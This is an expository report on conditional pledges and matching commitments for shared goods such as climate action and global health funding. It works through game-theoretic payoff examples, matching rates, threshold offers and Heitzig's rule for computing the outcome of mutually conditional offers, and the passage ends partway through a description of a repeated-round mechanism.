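# Conditional pledges and matching commitments in commons agreements

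## Why promises are made conditional

A conditional pledge is a public promise to act in which the amount of action depends on what others do or pay. Governments have made such pledges about emission cuts, rainforest funding and disease control, and private donors make them when they offer to match other people's gifts. The pledges usually concern a commons, which is something a group shares and each member can use without contributing to its upkeep, such as a stable climate or a fish stock. Economists call it free riding when members leave the upkeep to others. An unconditional promise gives others no reason to stop free riding, and it can leave whoever makes it worse off than if nobody had promised anything.

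### A game with two parties

A small game, which Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues used in *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments (Track 2)* (2023), puts numbers on the problem. Two parties (think of them as countries) each choose an effort between 0, which means cutting no emissions, and 1, which means cutting them all. Call the efforts m₁ and m₂. Party i then receives

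```
1 − 0.3 mᵢ² − 0.36 + 0.18 (m₁ + m₂)
```

The 1 is the party's income. The second term is the cost of its own effort, and each additional unit costs more than the last. If neither party makes any effort, each loses 0.36 to climate damage. Each unit of effort by either party reduces that loss by 0.18 for both.

At an effort of m, a little more effort lowers a party's payoff by 0.6m per unit (the slope of 0.3m²) and raises it by 0.18 per unit. The party does best when these are equal, at m = 0.3. The other party's effort does not appear in that equation, so 0.3 is the best choice whatever the other party does. With both at 0.3, each receives 1 − 0.027 − 0.36 + 0.108 = 0.721. This is the business-as-usual outcome, the term *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) uses for what happens without any cooperation. It is also a Nash equilibrium, because neither party can gain by changing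 its own choice alone.

Each party has ignored the 0.18 that each unit of its effort saves the other. If the two chose their efforts to maximize the sum of their payoffs, each would increase its effort until 0.6m = 0.36. Each would then choose m = 0.6 and receive 1 − 0.108 − 0.36 + 0.216 = 0.748. That outcome is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no change could benefit one party without harming the other. Business as usual is not Pareto-optimal, because both parties would gain by moving from 0.3 to 0.6.

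A Pareto-optimal outcome can be unfair, or even unacceptable to one party. Efforts of 0.5 and 0.75 are also Pareto-optimal, but they give the first party 0.790 and the second 0.696. The second party gets more than that under business as usual, so it would refuse.

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is common. Oechssler (2026), in *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments*, defines a dilemma game as one in which more effort by one party never hurts the others, and some Nash equilibrium is worse than another outcome for every party with a stake in the others' efforts. Overfishing and the sharing of NATO's costs both fit. The two-party game understates the problem in one respect, because the parties play it only once. Greenhouse gases build up over decades, and Harstad argues that this makes business as usual worse. A country that emits more now leaves a larger stock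 of gas, which pushes other countries to emit less later, and a country that delays investing in clean energy can likewise expect others to make up for it.

Now suppose party 1 unconditionally promises an effort of 0.6. Party 2 still does best with an effort of 0.3. In the table, party 1's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | Party 2 makes an effort of 0.3 | Party 2 makes an effort of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
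| Party 1 makes an effort of 0.3 | 0.721, 0.721 | 0.775, 0.694 |
| Party 1 makes an effort of 0.6 | 0.694, 0.775 | 0.748, 0.748 |

Party 2 free-rides and gets 0.775, more than it would under full cooperation. Party 1 gets 0.694, less than it had before it promised anything.

Suppose instead that party 1 promises 0.6 if party 2's effort is at least 0.6, and 0.3 otherwise. Party 2 can no longer reach 0.775. If its effort is below 0.6, the best it can get is the earlier 0.721, and if it meets the condition it gets 0.748. Going from 0.3 to 0.6 now leaves party 2 better off by 0.027, whereas under the unconditional promise it would have left party 2 worse off by the same amount.

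This only works if party 2 believes party 1. Party 2 can easily believe that party 1 will stay at 0.3 if the condition fails, because that suits party 1 anyway. The generous half of the promise is harder to believe, because once party 2 has made its effort of 0.6, party 1 would do better to go back on its word and collect 0.775.

### Pledges and commitments

In this report, a pledge is a public promise of action, binding or not, while a commitment is a promise that the party would lose something by dropping. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own climate plan, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and the targets in these plans are pledges. *International cooperation*, a chapter by the UN's climate science panel (the IPCC), lists among the arguments against the agreement that the targets are not legally binding at the international level.

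*Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* (Molina, Akçay and colleagues, 2020) models two countries that first announce how far they will match each other's emissions cuts, then decide how much to cut. If the announcements are binding, both countries emit less and are better off. If both countries are free to drop them, the only equilibrium is the one without an agreement. Molina and colleagues also think that countries are more likely to keep a conditional commitment than an unconditional one, because others cannot exploit it as easily. This is plausible, but they do not test it.

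No world government can enforce promises, so parties have to find ways to bind themselves. Oechssler suggests national laws for countries and, on a smaller scale, refundable deposits, contracts or smart contracts. Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that carry out a payment automatically. A conditional pledge also needs a trigger, the stated event or quantity that makes it take effect. In the game, the trigger is party 2's effort reaching 0.6.

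### Six forms of condition

- A matching rate fixes how much a party adds for each unit that others contribute, an idea whose theory goes back to the economist Joel Guttman in 1978. Until March 2025, US law in effect let the United States give one dollar for every two from other donors to the Global Fund, which pays for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria.
- A threshold offer takes effect, or steps up, once others reach a stated level. Norway has offered a rainforest fund up to $3 billion if the fund raises $10 billion by the end of 2026, and the EU once offered to deepen its emissions cut for 2020 from 20 to 30 per cent if other countries made comparable efforts.
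- A minimum participation rule keeps an agreement from binding anybody until enough parties have joined. In the US National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, which inspired the scheme of Heitzig and colleagues, states promise their electoral votes to the winner of the nationwide vote, but only once the member states hold a majority of those votes.
- A common commitment is one standard that every party accepts if the others do. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum corporate tax rate of 15 per cent.
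- A condition on finance ties a country's action to money from abroad. Indonesia's 2022 climate plan promised emissions 31.89 per cent below the projected level for 2030 from its own efforts, and 43.2 per cent below it with international support.
- A penalty on outsiders makes it costly to stay away. The EU charges importers of steel, cement and some other goods for the carbon emitted in making them, less any carbon price already paid in the country of origin; the economist William Nordhaus has proposed a climate club with a tariff on all imports from non-members.

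A pledge can combine these forms. Oechssler helped to run a fundraiser for Ukraine in which a donor promised X euros on condition that at least X people promised at least X euros each. Each donor set both a participation rule and a threshold by choosing one number. The fundraiser brought in more than €60,000, which shows that people can handle such a promise, though at a small scale and for a cause many presumably wanted to support anyway.

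### When the others fall short

The Global Fund's match has the longer record. The U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* barred any US contribution that would raise the country's share above 33 per cent of all money given to the fund, a matching rate of about 0.5. The government was to release money held back under this cap once other donors had paid more, but after 31 July each year it could spend that money on other aid programmes.

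For 2023 to 2025, the United States pledged up to $6 billion to the Global Fund, but other donors had to contribute $12 billion to release the full amount. They pledged just over $9.8 billion, so the American commitment came to about $4.9 billion, according to Friends of the Global Fight (2026), a US advocacy group. The United States had paid only $3.12 billion when Think Global Health's *The United States Maintains Its Global Fund Commitment* appeared.

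The legal cap lapsed when its authorisation expired on 25 March 2025, according to KFF, a health policy research organisation. The US administration still kept the ratio when it pledged $4.6 billion that November, according to RESULTS's *U.S. recommits to 1:2 match for Global Fund* (2025). The list of pledges that the Global Fund (2025) issued on the day shows about $6.7 billion from all other donors combined. At one American dollar for every two from other donors, the US would give roughly $3.4 billion, so the full $4.6 billion depended on further pledges.

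It is hard to tell whether the match makes others give more. Friends of the Global Fight is sure that it does in *The enduring impact of the 1:2 match requirement*. Each dollar from another donor brings in 50 cents more, and after the United States raised its pledge by 28 per cent in 2022, Canada, Germany, Japan and the European Commission raised theirs. But nobody knows what those donors would have given without the match, and $1.1 billion of the American offer in that round went unclaimed.

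Norway's offer to the Tropical Forest Forever Facility puts a different kind of pressure on other donors. The facility is a Brazilian initiative that plans to invest borrowed money and pay part of the returns to countries that keep their forests standing. The Norwegian Government (2025) made its loans conditional on the fund mobilising at least $10 billion by the end of 2026 and on Norway providing no more than 20 per cent of the total. Prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre, in his *Statement by the Prime Minister at the session on Climate and Nature*, applied the 20 per cent limit to the sponsors' capital. Read together, the conditions mean that Norway could lend only $2 billion if the fund mobilised exactly $10 billion, and could lend the full $3 billion only if the total reached $15 billion.

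At a summit on 11 November 2026, Brazil's environment minister put the money mobilised so far at $7.8 billion, which left the fund $2.2 billion short with seven weeks to go. Carbon Brief's *Forest funding pledges fall short* (2026) reports that the only new money that evening was $88 million from philanthropies. Indonesia repeated its offer of $1 billion, to follow once Brazil moves ahead with its contribution, while Norway was waiting for the total to reach its threshold. An extra dollar brings in nothing under a threshold offer until the total reaches the threshold, so a small donor that doubts the others has little reason to go first. Under a matching rate, every extra dollar brings in more money, up to the ceiling.

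Conditions can also reward countries for holding back. Heitzig and colleagues concede that countries which already act unconditionally may be at a disadvantage because they have less left to offer. Harstad describes a related problem with short-term climate agreements. A country that has already invested in renewable energy can limit emissions cheaply, so it ends up with a smaller emissions allowance in the bargaining, and countries that foresee this invest less.

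### Conditions in advance and retaliation afterwards

Parties can respond to each other without writing any condition down. Suppose two parties informally agree to make an effort of 0.6 in every round. If party 2 later drops back to 0.3, party 1 notices and does the same. The prospect of this response may keep party 2 at 0.6 if it cares enough about later rounds. Game theorists call such a plan a trigger strategy. The term is confusing because a breach triggers this plan, whereas a conditional pledge is usually triggered by something good that others have done.

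Retaliation comes only after party 1 notices the breach, and until then party 2 gets 0.775 and party 1 gets 0.694. Harstad therefore thinks it is arguably harder to get countries to comply than to get them to join. A country that stays out can expect the others to do less from the start, while one that joins and then defects benefits from their full effort for a time. Retaliation may also never come. When punishing also hurts the punisher, each injured party is tempted to leave it to the others, as Molina and colleagues point out. Canada found its obligations under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, too costly and simply withdrew in 2011.

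When a party states its condition in advance, the others know the terms before they choose, and a party that does less because the condition has failed is keeping its promise. Heitzig and colleagues count it as an advantage that rational parties could cooperate fully from the first round, without building trust in small steps. Conditional promises are harder to distinguish from retaliation when the conditions apply continuously. In Oechssler's mechanism, a government that deviates knows that the other countries' laws will respond automatically. This is also retaliation, but the parties have agreed to it beforehand, and no government has to bring itself to act later.

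### The choices a designer faces

Anyone who drafts or judges an agreement of this kind meets a series of choices, roughly in this order:

1. how much to match, and up to what ceiling;
2. whether to let parties submit fuller offers with several steps, and how to compute what each of them then owes;
3. how many parties must join before the agreement binds anybody;
4. whether to ask for one common commitment or for separate pledges;
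5. how to word a trigger so that outsiders can check it;
6. whether emission cuts should depend on finance;
7. whether to penalise countries that stay outside;
8. how to respond when a party breaks its promise;
9. how to win voters over to a promise that depends on foreigners;
10. what to change when an AI system negotiates or makes commitments for a person, a firm or a government.

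## Setting matching rates

A matching rate changes what a party gets for its own effort. If party 2 has promised to add one unit for each unit that party 1 contributes, each unit from party 1 raises the total by two. Guttman (1978), in *Understanding Collective Action*, built a two-stage procedure on this idea. In the first stage, all parties simultaneously announce the rates at which they will match each other's contributions. In the second stage, with the rates known and binding, each party chooses its flat contribution, the part that it makes whatever others do. It must then contribute that amount plus whatever its matching rate adds. No authority assigns shares, and the parties don't have to agree on a total. Guttman found that identical, self-interested parties with perfect information would still reach a Pareto-optimal outcome.

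### Solving the two-party game

Call the flat contributions a₁ and a₂ and the matching rates r₁ and r₂. The efforts are then

```
m₁ = a₁ + r₁ a₂
m₂ = a₂ + r₂ a₁
```

It is easiest to begin with the second stage, because parties that announce rates will think ahead to it. If party 1 adds a unit to its flat contribution, its own effort increases by 1 and party 2's by r₂. This costs party 1 0.6m₁ and brings it 0.18 for each of the 1 + r₂ units. Party 1 stops where the two are equal, and party 2 does the same:

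```
0.6 m₁ = 0.18 (1 + r₂), so m₁ = 0.3 (1 + r₂)
0.6 m₂ = 0.18 (1 + r₁), so m₂ = 0.3 (1 + r₁)
```

Each party's effort depends on the other party's rate. If both rates are 0, both efforts are 0.3, as in business as usual. If both rates are 1, both efforts are 0.6 and each party gets 0.748 instead of 0.721. Both equations then reduce to a₁ + a₂ = 0.6, so it doesn't matter who makes the flat contributions. If party 1 contributed all 0.6, party 2 would still owe 0.6 in matching.

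Whether the parties would choose rates of 1 depends on what each gains by matching. Suppose that neither matches at first, and party 1 then offers half a unit for each unit from party 2. Party 2 responds with an effort of 0.45. Party 1 still wants to make an effort of only 0.3, and matching accounts for 0.225 of that, so it cuts its flat contribution to 0.075. Its payoff rises from 0.721 to 0.748 although it does no more than before, while party 2's payoff falls to 0.714. Party 2 has an equally good reason to announce its own rate.

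Boadway, Song and Tremblay (2006), in *Commitment and Matching Contributions to Public Goods*, explain why the parties stop raising their matching rates once the two rates multiply to 1. Party 1 can obtain another unit of combined effort in two ways. It can increase its flat contribution by 1/(1 + r₂) and let party 2's matching supply the rest. Or it can get party 2 to contribute 1/(1 + r₁) more and match that with r₁/(1 + r₁). As long as the rates multiply to less than 1, the second way takes less effort from party 1. The same holds for party 2, so both want to raise their rates. Once the rates multiply to 1, both ways take the same effort, which is half a unit in this game.

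From there, neither party gains by changing its rate. If party 1 cuts its rate to 0.9, party 2 stops making a flat contribution, and party 1 contributes 0.6, which party 2 matches in full. Both efforts stay at 0.6, so party 1 gains nothing. If party 1 raises its rate to 1.1, party 2 contributes 0.63 and party 1 owes 0.693. Party 1's payoff falls to about 0.734, and party 2's rises to about 0.759.

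### Unequal parties

Countries differ in what they lose from climate change and in what emission cuts cost them. *The Efficiency of Voluntary Pollution Abatement when Countries can Commit* (Boadway, Song and Tremblay, 2009) found that the equilibrium matching rates of two unequal countries still multiply to 1. If one country matches at 2, the other matches at 0.5.

Suppose each unit of effort saves party 1 only 0.12 but saves party 2 0.24, and costs are unchanged. The table compares five arrangements, listing party 1 first in each pair. A party's net gain is its benefit from all effort, minus the cost of its own effort, plus or minus any payments.

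| Arrangement | Matching rates | Efforts | Net gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | none | 0.20, 0.40 | 0.060, 0.096 |
| Each party chooses its rate | 0.71, 1.41 | 0.48, 0.68 | 0.070, 0.140 |
| The same, but only effort beyond business as usual counts | 0.79, 1.26 | 0.45, 0.72 | 0.079, 0.126 |
| The agreement fixes both rates at 1 | 1, 1 | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.000, 0.192 |
| Each party chooses its rate, then they trade quotas | 0.50, 2.00 | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.108, 0.108 |

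When the parties choose their own rates, party 2 makes 59 per cent of the total effort and party 1 makes 41 per cent. Economists call these Lindahl shares, after Erik Lindahl. Each party's share reflects how much it values one more unit of the shared good, and at these shares all parties want the same total. A party that gains little from the agreement therefore does less, which may help to keep it in. Boadway and colleagues report that Danziger and Schnytzer proved in 1991 that matching leads to Lindahl shares for any number of players and a wide range of preferences.

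An agreement with a single rate loses this advantage. With both rates fixed at 1, party 2 wants an effort of 0.8 and party 1 wants 0.4. Party 1 cuts its flat contribution to zero but still has to match party 2's 0.8, which wipes out the 0.060 it had without an agreement. Buchholz, Cornes and Rübbelke have studied when such corner solutions, in which a party's flat contribution is zero, arise. Molina and colleagues report from this line of work that matching among unequal players often ends in an inefficient corner solution. In their own model, two countries avoid this problem, however unequal they are, because each picks its own rate.

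The parties can also disagree about the baseline for counting effort. Party 2 would make an effort of 0.4 without an agreement. If all effort counts, party 1 has to match some of what party 2 would have done anyway. If only effort beyond business as usual counts, party 2 does more and party 1 does less. Both results are Pareto-optimal, so the parties cannot choose between them on grounds of efficiency. In practice, nobody observes business as usual, so a country that exaggerates its future emissions can count changes that would have happened anyway as a contribution.

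The theorists ran into the same difficulty. Boadway and colleagues took each country's emissions without an agreement as given. Molina and colleagues object that the result then holds only if at least one country is emitting more than is in its own interest, so some of the credited cuts would have happened without any matching. They start from business as usual instead, and find that binding matching rates leave two countries emitting less and better off.

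Matching alone does not put the cuts where they are cheapest. In the second row of the table, the last unit of effort costs 0.41 for party 2 but only 0.29 for party 1. Boadway and colleagues therefore add a third stage, in which countries trade emission quotas. Party 2 then commits to 0.8 but pays party 1 to take over 0.2 of it, at 0.36 per unit. The combined gain rises from 0.210 to 0.216, but party 2 would prefer matching without trade, because the prospect of trading changes the matching rates and reduces its gain from 0.140 to 0.108. Trading also requires more commitment from both countries, since each must honour the quotas as well as the rates.

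### When only one party can commit

Some governments can make more binding commitments than others. Boadway and colleagues model a case with two countries, Rome and Greece, where only Rome can commit to a matching rate. Rome raises its rate until its own flat contribution falls to zero, but total contributions stay below the efficient level. Rome does better than if both could commit, while Greece does worse than if neither had made a commitment.

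The two-party game with equal parties gives a milder result. If only party 1 can commit, its best matching rate is about 0.78. Party 1's effort is then 0.42 and party 2's is 0.53. Party 1 gets a payoff of 0.759, more than the 0.748 it would get if both matched, while party 2 gets 0.726, slightly more than under business as usual. Whether the other party loses therefore depends on the payoffs, but in both models the party that can commit gets most of the gain.

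Party 1 can take even more with a threshold offer. Its best offer is to make an effort of about 0.54 if party 2 makes one of about 0.68, and to return to business as usual otherwise. Party 1 then gets 0.772, and party 2 gets the same 0.721 as before. Boadway and colleagues show that such an offer always leads to an efficient outcome, and that how the parties divide the gain depends on what happens after a refusal. If party 1 could bind itself to do nothing after a refusal, party 2 would get only 0.667 by refusing, so party 1 could ask for still more. Boadway and colleagues leave open what determines which countries can commit.

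### Larger groups and outsiders

In a large group, each party receives only a small part of the benefit of its own effort, so the others must match a lot to make up for the rest. Coleman (2014), in *Unilateral Climate Regulation*, supposes that an economy as large as the United States or China might receive a twentieth of the benefit of its own emission cuts. The other countries would together have to cut 19 tonnes for each tonne it cut to give it a reason to weigh the full benefit. With 20 identical countries, each would match every other at a rate of 1.

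Boadway and colleagues extended their result to any number of countries. For each pair, the two rates again multiply to 1. Molina and colleagues found gaps in the proof, which they closed for two countries but left open for the general case. The best support for larger groups is a simulation by Kawamata and Horita (2014), described in *Coalition Stability in International Environmental Matching Agreements* (Süring and Weikard, 2024). With six world regions, matching led to considerably larger emission cuts and higher combined welfare, but the simulation did not test whether any region would rather leave.

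The two-party game also leaves out income effects. When others contribute more to a shared good, a party is in effect richer, so it cuts its own contribution by less than that increase. Guttman (1982), in *A Non-Cournot Model of Voluntary Collective Action*, concluded that this makes matching less worthwhile, especially in large groups. For 100 identical parties that each spend 1 per cent of their income on the good, he calculated a matching rate of about 0.33, compared with an efficient rate of 1.

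This conflicts with what Danziger and Schnytzer proved, and with the Rome and Greece model, which includes income effects and still produces efficient rates when both countries can commit. The disagreement seems to come from the standard formula Guttman used for how far a party cuts back when others give more. That formula leaves out the extra matching the party then owes. In the Rome and Greece model, this extra matching cancels the income effect once the rates multiply to 1, so the later result seems more reliable. Another of Guttman's concerns about large groups still applies. Each party has to know what all the others contribute, what rates they have announced and how much they value the good, and this is harder to find out as the group grows.

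The discussion so far has assumed that every party takes part. Fujita (2011), in *Realization of a self-enforcing international environmental agreement by matching schemes*, asks whether a country would rather stay outside. In his example, four identical countries each gain one unit from every unit of effort any of them makes, and an effort of x costs the country making it x²/2. Without an agreement, each makes an effort of 1 and gets 3.5. If all four cooperate, each makes an effort of 4 and gets 8. If one country left an ordinary agreement, it would make an effort of 1 and the other three would each make an effort of 3. The country that left would get 9.5, which is more than the 8 it would get by staying, so it would leave.

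Fujita's remedy is for members to match the flat contributions of outsiders as well. If one country leaves, the other three lower their common rate from 1 to about 0.92. Each unit of effort by the outsider still brings about 2.76 units from the members, so the outsider chooses an effort of 3.76. Its payoff is then 7.07, less than the 8 it would have received as a member.

Süring and Weikard tested this on 12 world regions with different costs and benefits:

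- If members matched only each other, no agreement was stable, whereas an ordinary agreement without matching at least held two regions together.
- If members matched only outsiders, two regions stayed in.
- If members matched everybody, all 12 regions stayed in, but no smaller group was stable.

This is encouraging for an agreement that everybody joins, but much less so for one that has to start small. Members would also have to promise extra cuts in response to countries that have refused to sign, which may be hard to defend at home. The approach assumes that members honour the agreed rate, and Süring and Weikard point out that free riding returns if members can quietly match less.

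Outsiders can also do harm, because when members cut their emissions, the damage from each further tonne falls, which gives outsiders a reason to emit more. Molina and colleagues therefore think that all countries will probably have to sign, and suggest a minimum participation rule that includes them all.

### Experiments on matching

Guttman (1986), in *Matching behavior and collective action. Some experimental evidence*, tested his theory in a computer laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles. Groups of three to six people played repeated rounds of a public goods game. Their contributions rose and fell together, whereas conventional theory predicts that people give less when others give more. Combined contributions first declined and later recovered.

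Bracht, Figuières and Ratto (2008) compared two related schemes in a game played in pairs. In one, players could subsidise each other's contributions, which works much like matching. The other rewarded players for giving more than their partner and penalised them for giving less. Both schemes increased contributions, but the theory predicted the amounts less reliably when players set the subsidies themselves. Molina and colleagues count both experiments as evidence that matching can increase contributions to a public good. Neither experiment involved stakes or politics similar to those of a climate treaty.

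Neither experiment shows how high a rate should be, but Karlan and List's charity experiment, *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (2007), comes closer. They sent fundraising letters to about 50,000 previous donors of a US non-profit organisation. Some letters offered no match, and others offered one, two or three dollars for each dollar given. Offering a match increased the revenue per letter by 19 per cent and the likelihood of a gift by 22 per cent. Offering two or three dollars instead of one made no further difference.

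In the two-party game, by contrast, raising the other party's rate from 1 to 2 would increase a party's preferred effort from 0.6 to 0.9. Private donors evidently do not calculate this way. A finance ministry might, but we cannot tell from this experiment. The donors also did not announce matching rates of their own, so the experiment tests how people respond to a match but not whether parties would choose good rates.

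### Writing a matching rate into law

The procedure depends on parties being bound to their matching rates before they choose their flat contributions, since each is tempted to skip the matching afterwards. Guttman expects them to resist that temptation because they will meet repeatedly, with no known end, and nobody will believe a party's next offer if it broke the last one. This argument is more convincing for neighbours who share a well than for governments that change every few years.

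Molina and colleagues would make the rates legally binding in a treaty. They argue that countries would give up little sovereignty, since each picks its own rate and may pick zero. Countries would also remain free to adjust their flat contributions, so they could do more without renegotiating the treaty if they learned that climate damage was worse than they thought.

Coleman sees no prospect of a binding global treaty and suggests that countries instead adopt domestic climate rules that automatically become stricter if other countries tighten theirs. The European Union, for example, could commit to stricter rules if the United States or China adopted somewhat stricter ones. Such a law would not require a common text or an international body, and other governments would know in advance how their own action would change the country's rules.

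A matching commitment would need a credible way to compare how strict different countries' rules are. For this reason Coleman prefers carbon taxes and public funding for clean technology to efficiency standards and cap-and-trade systems, in which a government issues a limited number of emission permits that companies can trade. Foreigners can easily see a tax per tonne, but so can voters. That is a political disadvantage, because many economists and lawyers have thought that climate policy survives better when its costs are hard to see.

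He also warns against a popular alternative, linking the permit markets of different countries. Companies in a linked market buy permits where they are cheapest, so a government can raise money by issuing more of them. Unlike a matching clause, which rewards a country for tightening its rules, linking gives it a reason to weaken them.

Governments have made conditional pledges similar to such clauses, but without adopting a matching rate. Australia and the EU both made conditional offers under the Kyoto Protocol. During the 2015 Paris Agreement negotiations, some countries said they would carry out their plans in full only if other parties made enough effort, but according to Süring and Weikard, none specified how much was enough.

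## Offering conditional contributions and computing the outcome

A country can make its contribution conditional by pledging, "I will contribute *a* if the others contribute at least *A*." Unlike a party that matches from the first unit, it owes nothing until the others reach *A*, and it knows from the start that it will owe at most *a*.

Conditional offers can be circular. If two countries each promise to cut emissions provided that the other does, they keep their promises whether both cut or neither does. The parties therefore need a rule, fixed beforehand, for working out what everyone owes.

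### The largest combination that the offers allow

Heitzig (2025), in *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments*, proposes such a rule. Each party files a conditional commitment function, which states how much it commits itself to do for each level of action by the others. The function may never slope downwards, so a party cannot offer to do less when the others do more. Write cᵢ for party i's function, aᵢ for its action beyond business as usual, and a₋ᵢ for the actions of all the other parties. A combination of actions is feasible if it asks no party for more than it has offered:

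```
aᵢ ≤ cᵢ(a₋ᵢ)   for every party i
```

Doing nothing is always feasible, and other combinations may be feasible too. Under Heitzig's rule, the parties owe the largest one.

There is always a largest feasible combination of actions. If two combinations are feasible, a new one can be formed by giving each party the higher of its two actions. Each party then faces others who do at least as much as in either original combination. Since no party offers less when others do more, each has offered at least the higher of its two actions, so the new combination is also feasible.

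Anyone who has the functions can find the largest combination by working downwards. They start each party at the most it has offered under any circumstances, then reduce its amount to what it has offered given the others' current amounts. They repeat the reduction until no amount changes.

In the two-party game from the first section, suppose each party offers an effort of 0.6 if the other's effort is at least 0.6, and 0.3 otherwise. Both efforts start at 0.6 and both conditions hold, so the calculation ends there. Efforts of 0.3 would also be consistent with the offers, but they are smaller.

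Heitzig also considers the opposite rule, under which the parties would owe the smallest combination of contributions consistent with their offers. If the offers had thresholds, no party would make an effort beyond business as usual in equilibrium. Somebody would have to contribute unconditionally to trigger the others' conditional offers, and the others would do better to accept that contribution and give nothing in return.

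A function can have steps, slopes or both. A matching rate is a sloping function, but matching schemes prescribe how one party's contribution depends on another's, whereas here each party designs its own function. The actions can also differ in kind. Heitzig illustrates this with the 1978 summit of leading industrial countries in Bonn, which produced a package of concessions on oil, trade and economic growth after long preparation. The negotiators had made at least 22 demands of each other. He reconstructs the same package from eight statements, two of them unconditional. The United States would reduce oil imports if France cut tariffs, France would cut tariffs if Germany stimulated growth, Germany would do so if Britain cut tariffs, and so on through Japan and Canada back to the United States. Because these conditions form a complete circle, all the concessions would take effect together.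 If any one government had withdrawn its conditional offer, only the two unconditional concessions would have remained.

### Four countries

Heitzig and colleagues imagine countries writing their offers into national law. Country A passes a law to cut its emissions by 1 GtC (a billion tonnes of carbon) for every 2 GtC cut worldwide, up to 10 GtC a year. Countries B, C and D each pass a law to cut 8 GtC if worldwide cuts total at least 30 GtC. The amounts are only for illustration, since the whole world emits roughly 11 GtC a year.

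The worldwide total includes each country's own cuts. A therefore matches the other countries' cuts tonne for tonne, up to 10, and B acts if the other three together cut at least 22. The table shows the calculation for three cases.

| | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All four countries take part** | | | | | |
| Most that each has offered | 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 34 |
| After checking the conditions | 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 34 |
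| **D repeals its law** | | | | | |
| Most that each has offered | 10 | 8 | 8 | – | 26 |
| After the first check | 10 | 0 | 0 | – | 10 |
| After the second check | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| **D repeals its law, but B and C have made a lower offer too** | | | | | |
| Most that each has offered | 10 | 8 | 8 | – | 26 |
| After the first check | 10 | 5 | 5 | – | 20 |
| After the second check | 10 | 5 | 5 | – | 20 |

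With all four laws in force, the countries owe 10, 8, 8 and 8. They don't have to sign a treaty, and the last country to pass its law triggers the others' obligations. If D repeals its law, the remaining offers add up to only 26. B and C then owe nothing, so A has nothing to match.

D could cause the same collapse without leaving. If it lowered its offer from 8 to 3 and kept its condition, the total would be 29, just under the threshold, and everyone's obligation would again fall to zero.

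A second, lower offer prevents this. Suppose B, C and D had each also offered to cut 5 if the total reached 15. A needs no second offer, because its first one already covers lower totals. As long as D takes part, the extra offers change nothing, since the countries owe the largest feasible combination. If D leaves, A still cuts 10 and B and C cut 5 each.

The lower offers make the agreement less fragile, but they also make it easier for D to free-ride. Without them, the world would lose 34 GtC of cuts if D left, which is a strong reason for D to stay. With them, it would lose only 14 GtC, while D would save just as much by leaving.

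Sloping functions are another way to avoid a sudden collapse. If a country with such a function falls into recession, it can lower its offer, and the other countries' obligations adjust without any of them amending a law. Countries can add new subjects in the same way. In Heitzig and colleagues' example, B later offers $10 billion to a compensation fund if a fifth country lowers certain tariffs to 10 per cent, and both promises become binding once that country passes a matching law.

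The rule can also hold parties to more effort than is good for them. Suppose both parties in the two-party game offer 0.8 for 0.8. Each then receives 0.736, less than the 0.748 it would get at 0.6, because the burden of the extra effort exceeds its benefit. If one party withdraws its offer, both fall back to an effort of 0.3 and a payoff of 0.721. To move down to 0.6 instead, they first have to file lower offers, which have no effect at the time, and then withdraw the higher ones. Heitzig and colleagues saw learning algorithms struggle with this in simulations, and a parliament might too, since it would have to pass a law with no immediate effect.

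### Good and bad equilibria

The computed outcome may be a poor one. Heitzig proves that any combination of actions that leaves no party worse off than under business as usual can be a Nash equilibrium of his scheme. This includes business as usual. If nobody else has offered anything, a conditional offer changes nothing, so no party gains by making one.

The bad equilibria disappear if groups of parties can change their offers together. Game theorists call an equilibrium strong if no group could make all its members better off by changing their offers in this way. Heitzig proves that the strong equilibria of his scheme lead exactly to the core, the set of outcomes in which no group could make all its members better off on its own, with everybody else going back to business as usual. These outcomes are also Pareto-optimal. Countries that can talk beforehand may still disagree about which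 one to choose, because the core usually contains many. The core can also be empty, though Heitzig shows that it is not for several common types of problem.

The core may also exclude the outcome that is best for the world as a whole. In one of Heitzig's examples, three countries gain 1, 1.5 and 2 from each unit of total cuts, and the country that gains least can cut most cheaply. Total welfare would be highest if they cut 9, 4.5 and 6.75 units. The first country would then have a net gain of 0, compared with 5.5 under business as usual, so it would refuse. Since an offer can include money, the other two could pay the first to cut more.

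How the parties divide the gain may depend on who makes an offer first. Suppose each party in turn picks the combination it likes best among those the existing offers allow, then offers everything it could do without being worse off than under that combination. Heitzig proves that one round of this is enough to reach the core. But the first party has no offers to choose from, so it offers away its whole gain, while the last can pick whatever suits it best. If the parties instead know the order in advance and look ahead, the first party has the advantage. It can make a demanding offer that the others will accept because it is still better than nothing, like the threshold offer in the previous section that gave party 1 the entire gain. Heitzig and colleagues likewise suspect that countries with fast legislatures could set the terms for the rest.

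### Offers in repeated rounds

Parties that cannot coordinate in advance may still reach a good outcome by trial and error. Economists in Heidelberg developed the conditional contribution mechanism for this purpose. Reischmann (2015), in *Essays on the Conditional Contribution Mechanism for Public Good Provision*, begins with a version in which each person either contributes or does not. Each person names a number k, meaning "I will contribute if at least k people, including me, do so." The organiser finds the largest number K for which at least K people have named K or less, and those people contribute.

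Suppose five people each have one euro, and every euro contributed is worth 0.40 to each of them. If all five contribute, each ends up with 2.00, instead of 1.00 if nobody does. Now suppose three of them pledge to contribute if at least three people do in total, and the other two refuse unconditionally. The three contribute and end up with 1.20 each, while the other two get 2.20. None of the three gains by withdrawing, because the other two contributors would then withdraw as well. The outcome is also Pareto-optimal, since the two free riders would lose if they joined. A mechanism that guarantees Pareto-optimal outcomes therefore does not guarantee that everybody contributes.

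In the more general version, which Oechssler extended in 2026 to contributions of any size and several kinds at once, each round has four steps:

1. Each party files two offers of the form "I will contribute *a* if the others contribute at least *A* in total."
2. The organiser lists every combination of contributions that fits at least one offer from each party, and picks one of them at random. If there is none, business as usual applies.
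3. The organiser replaces both of a party's offers with a single one, to contribute what it has just been assigned if the others contribute what they have been assigned.
4. The parties see the outcome and these revised offers, but not the original ones, and file new offers for the next round.

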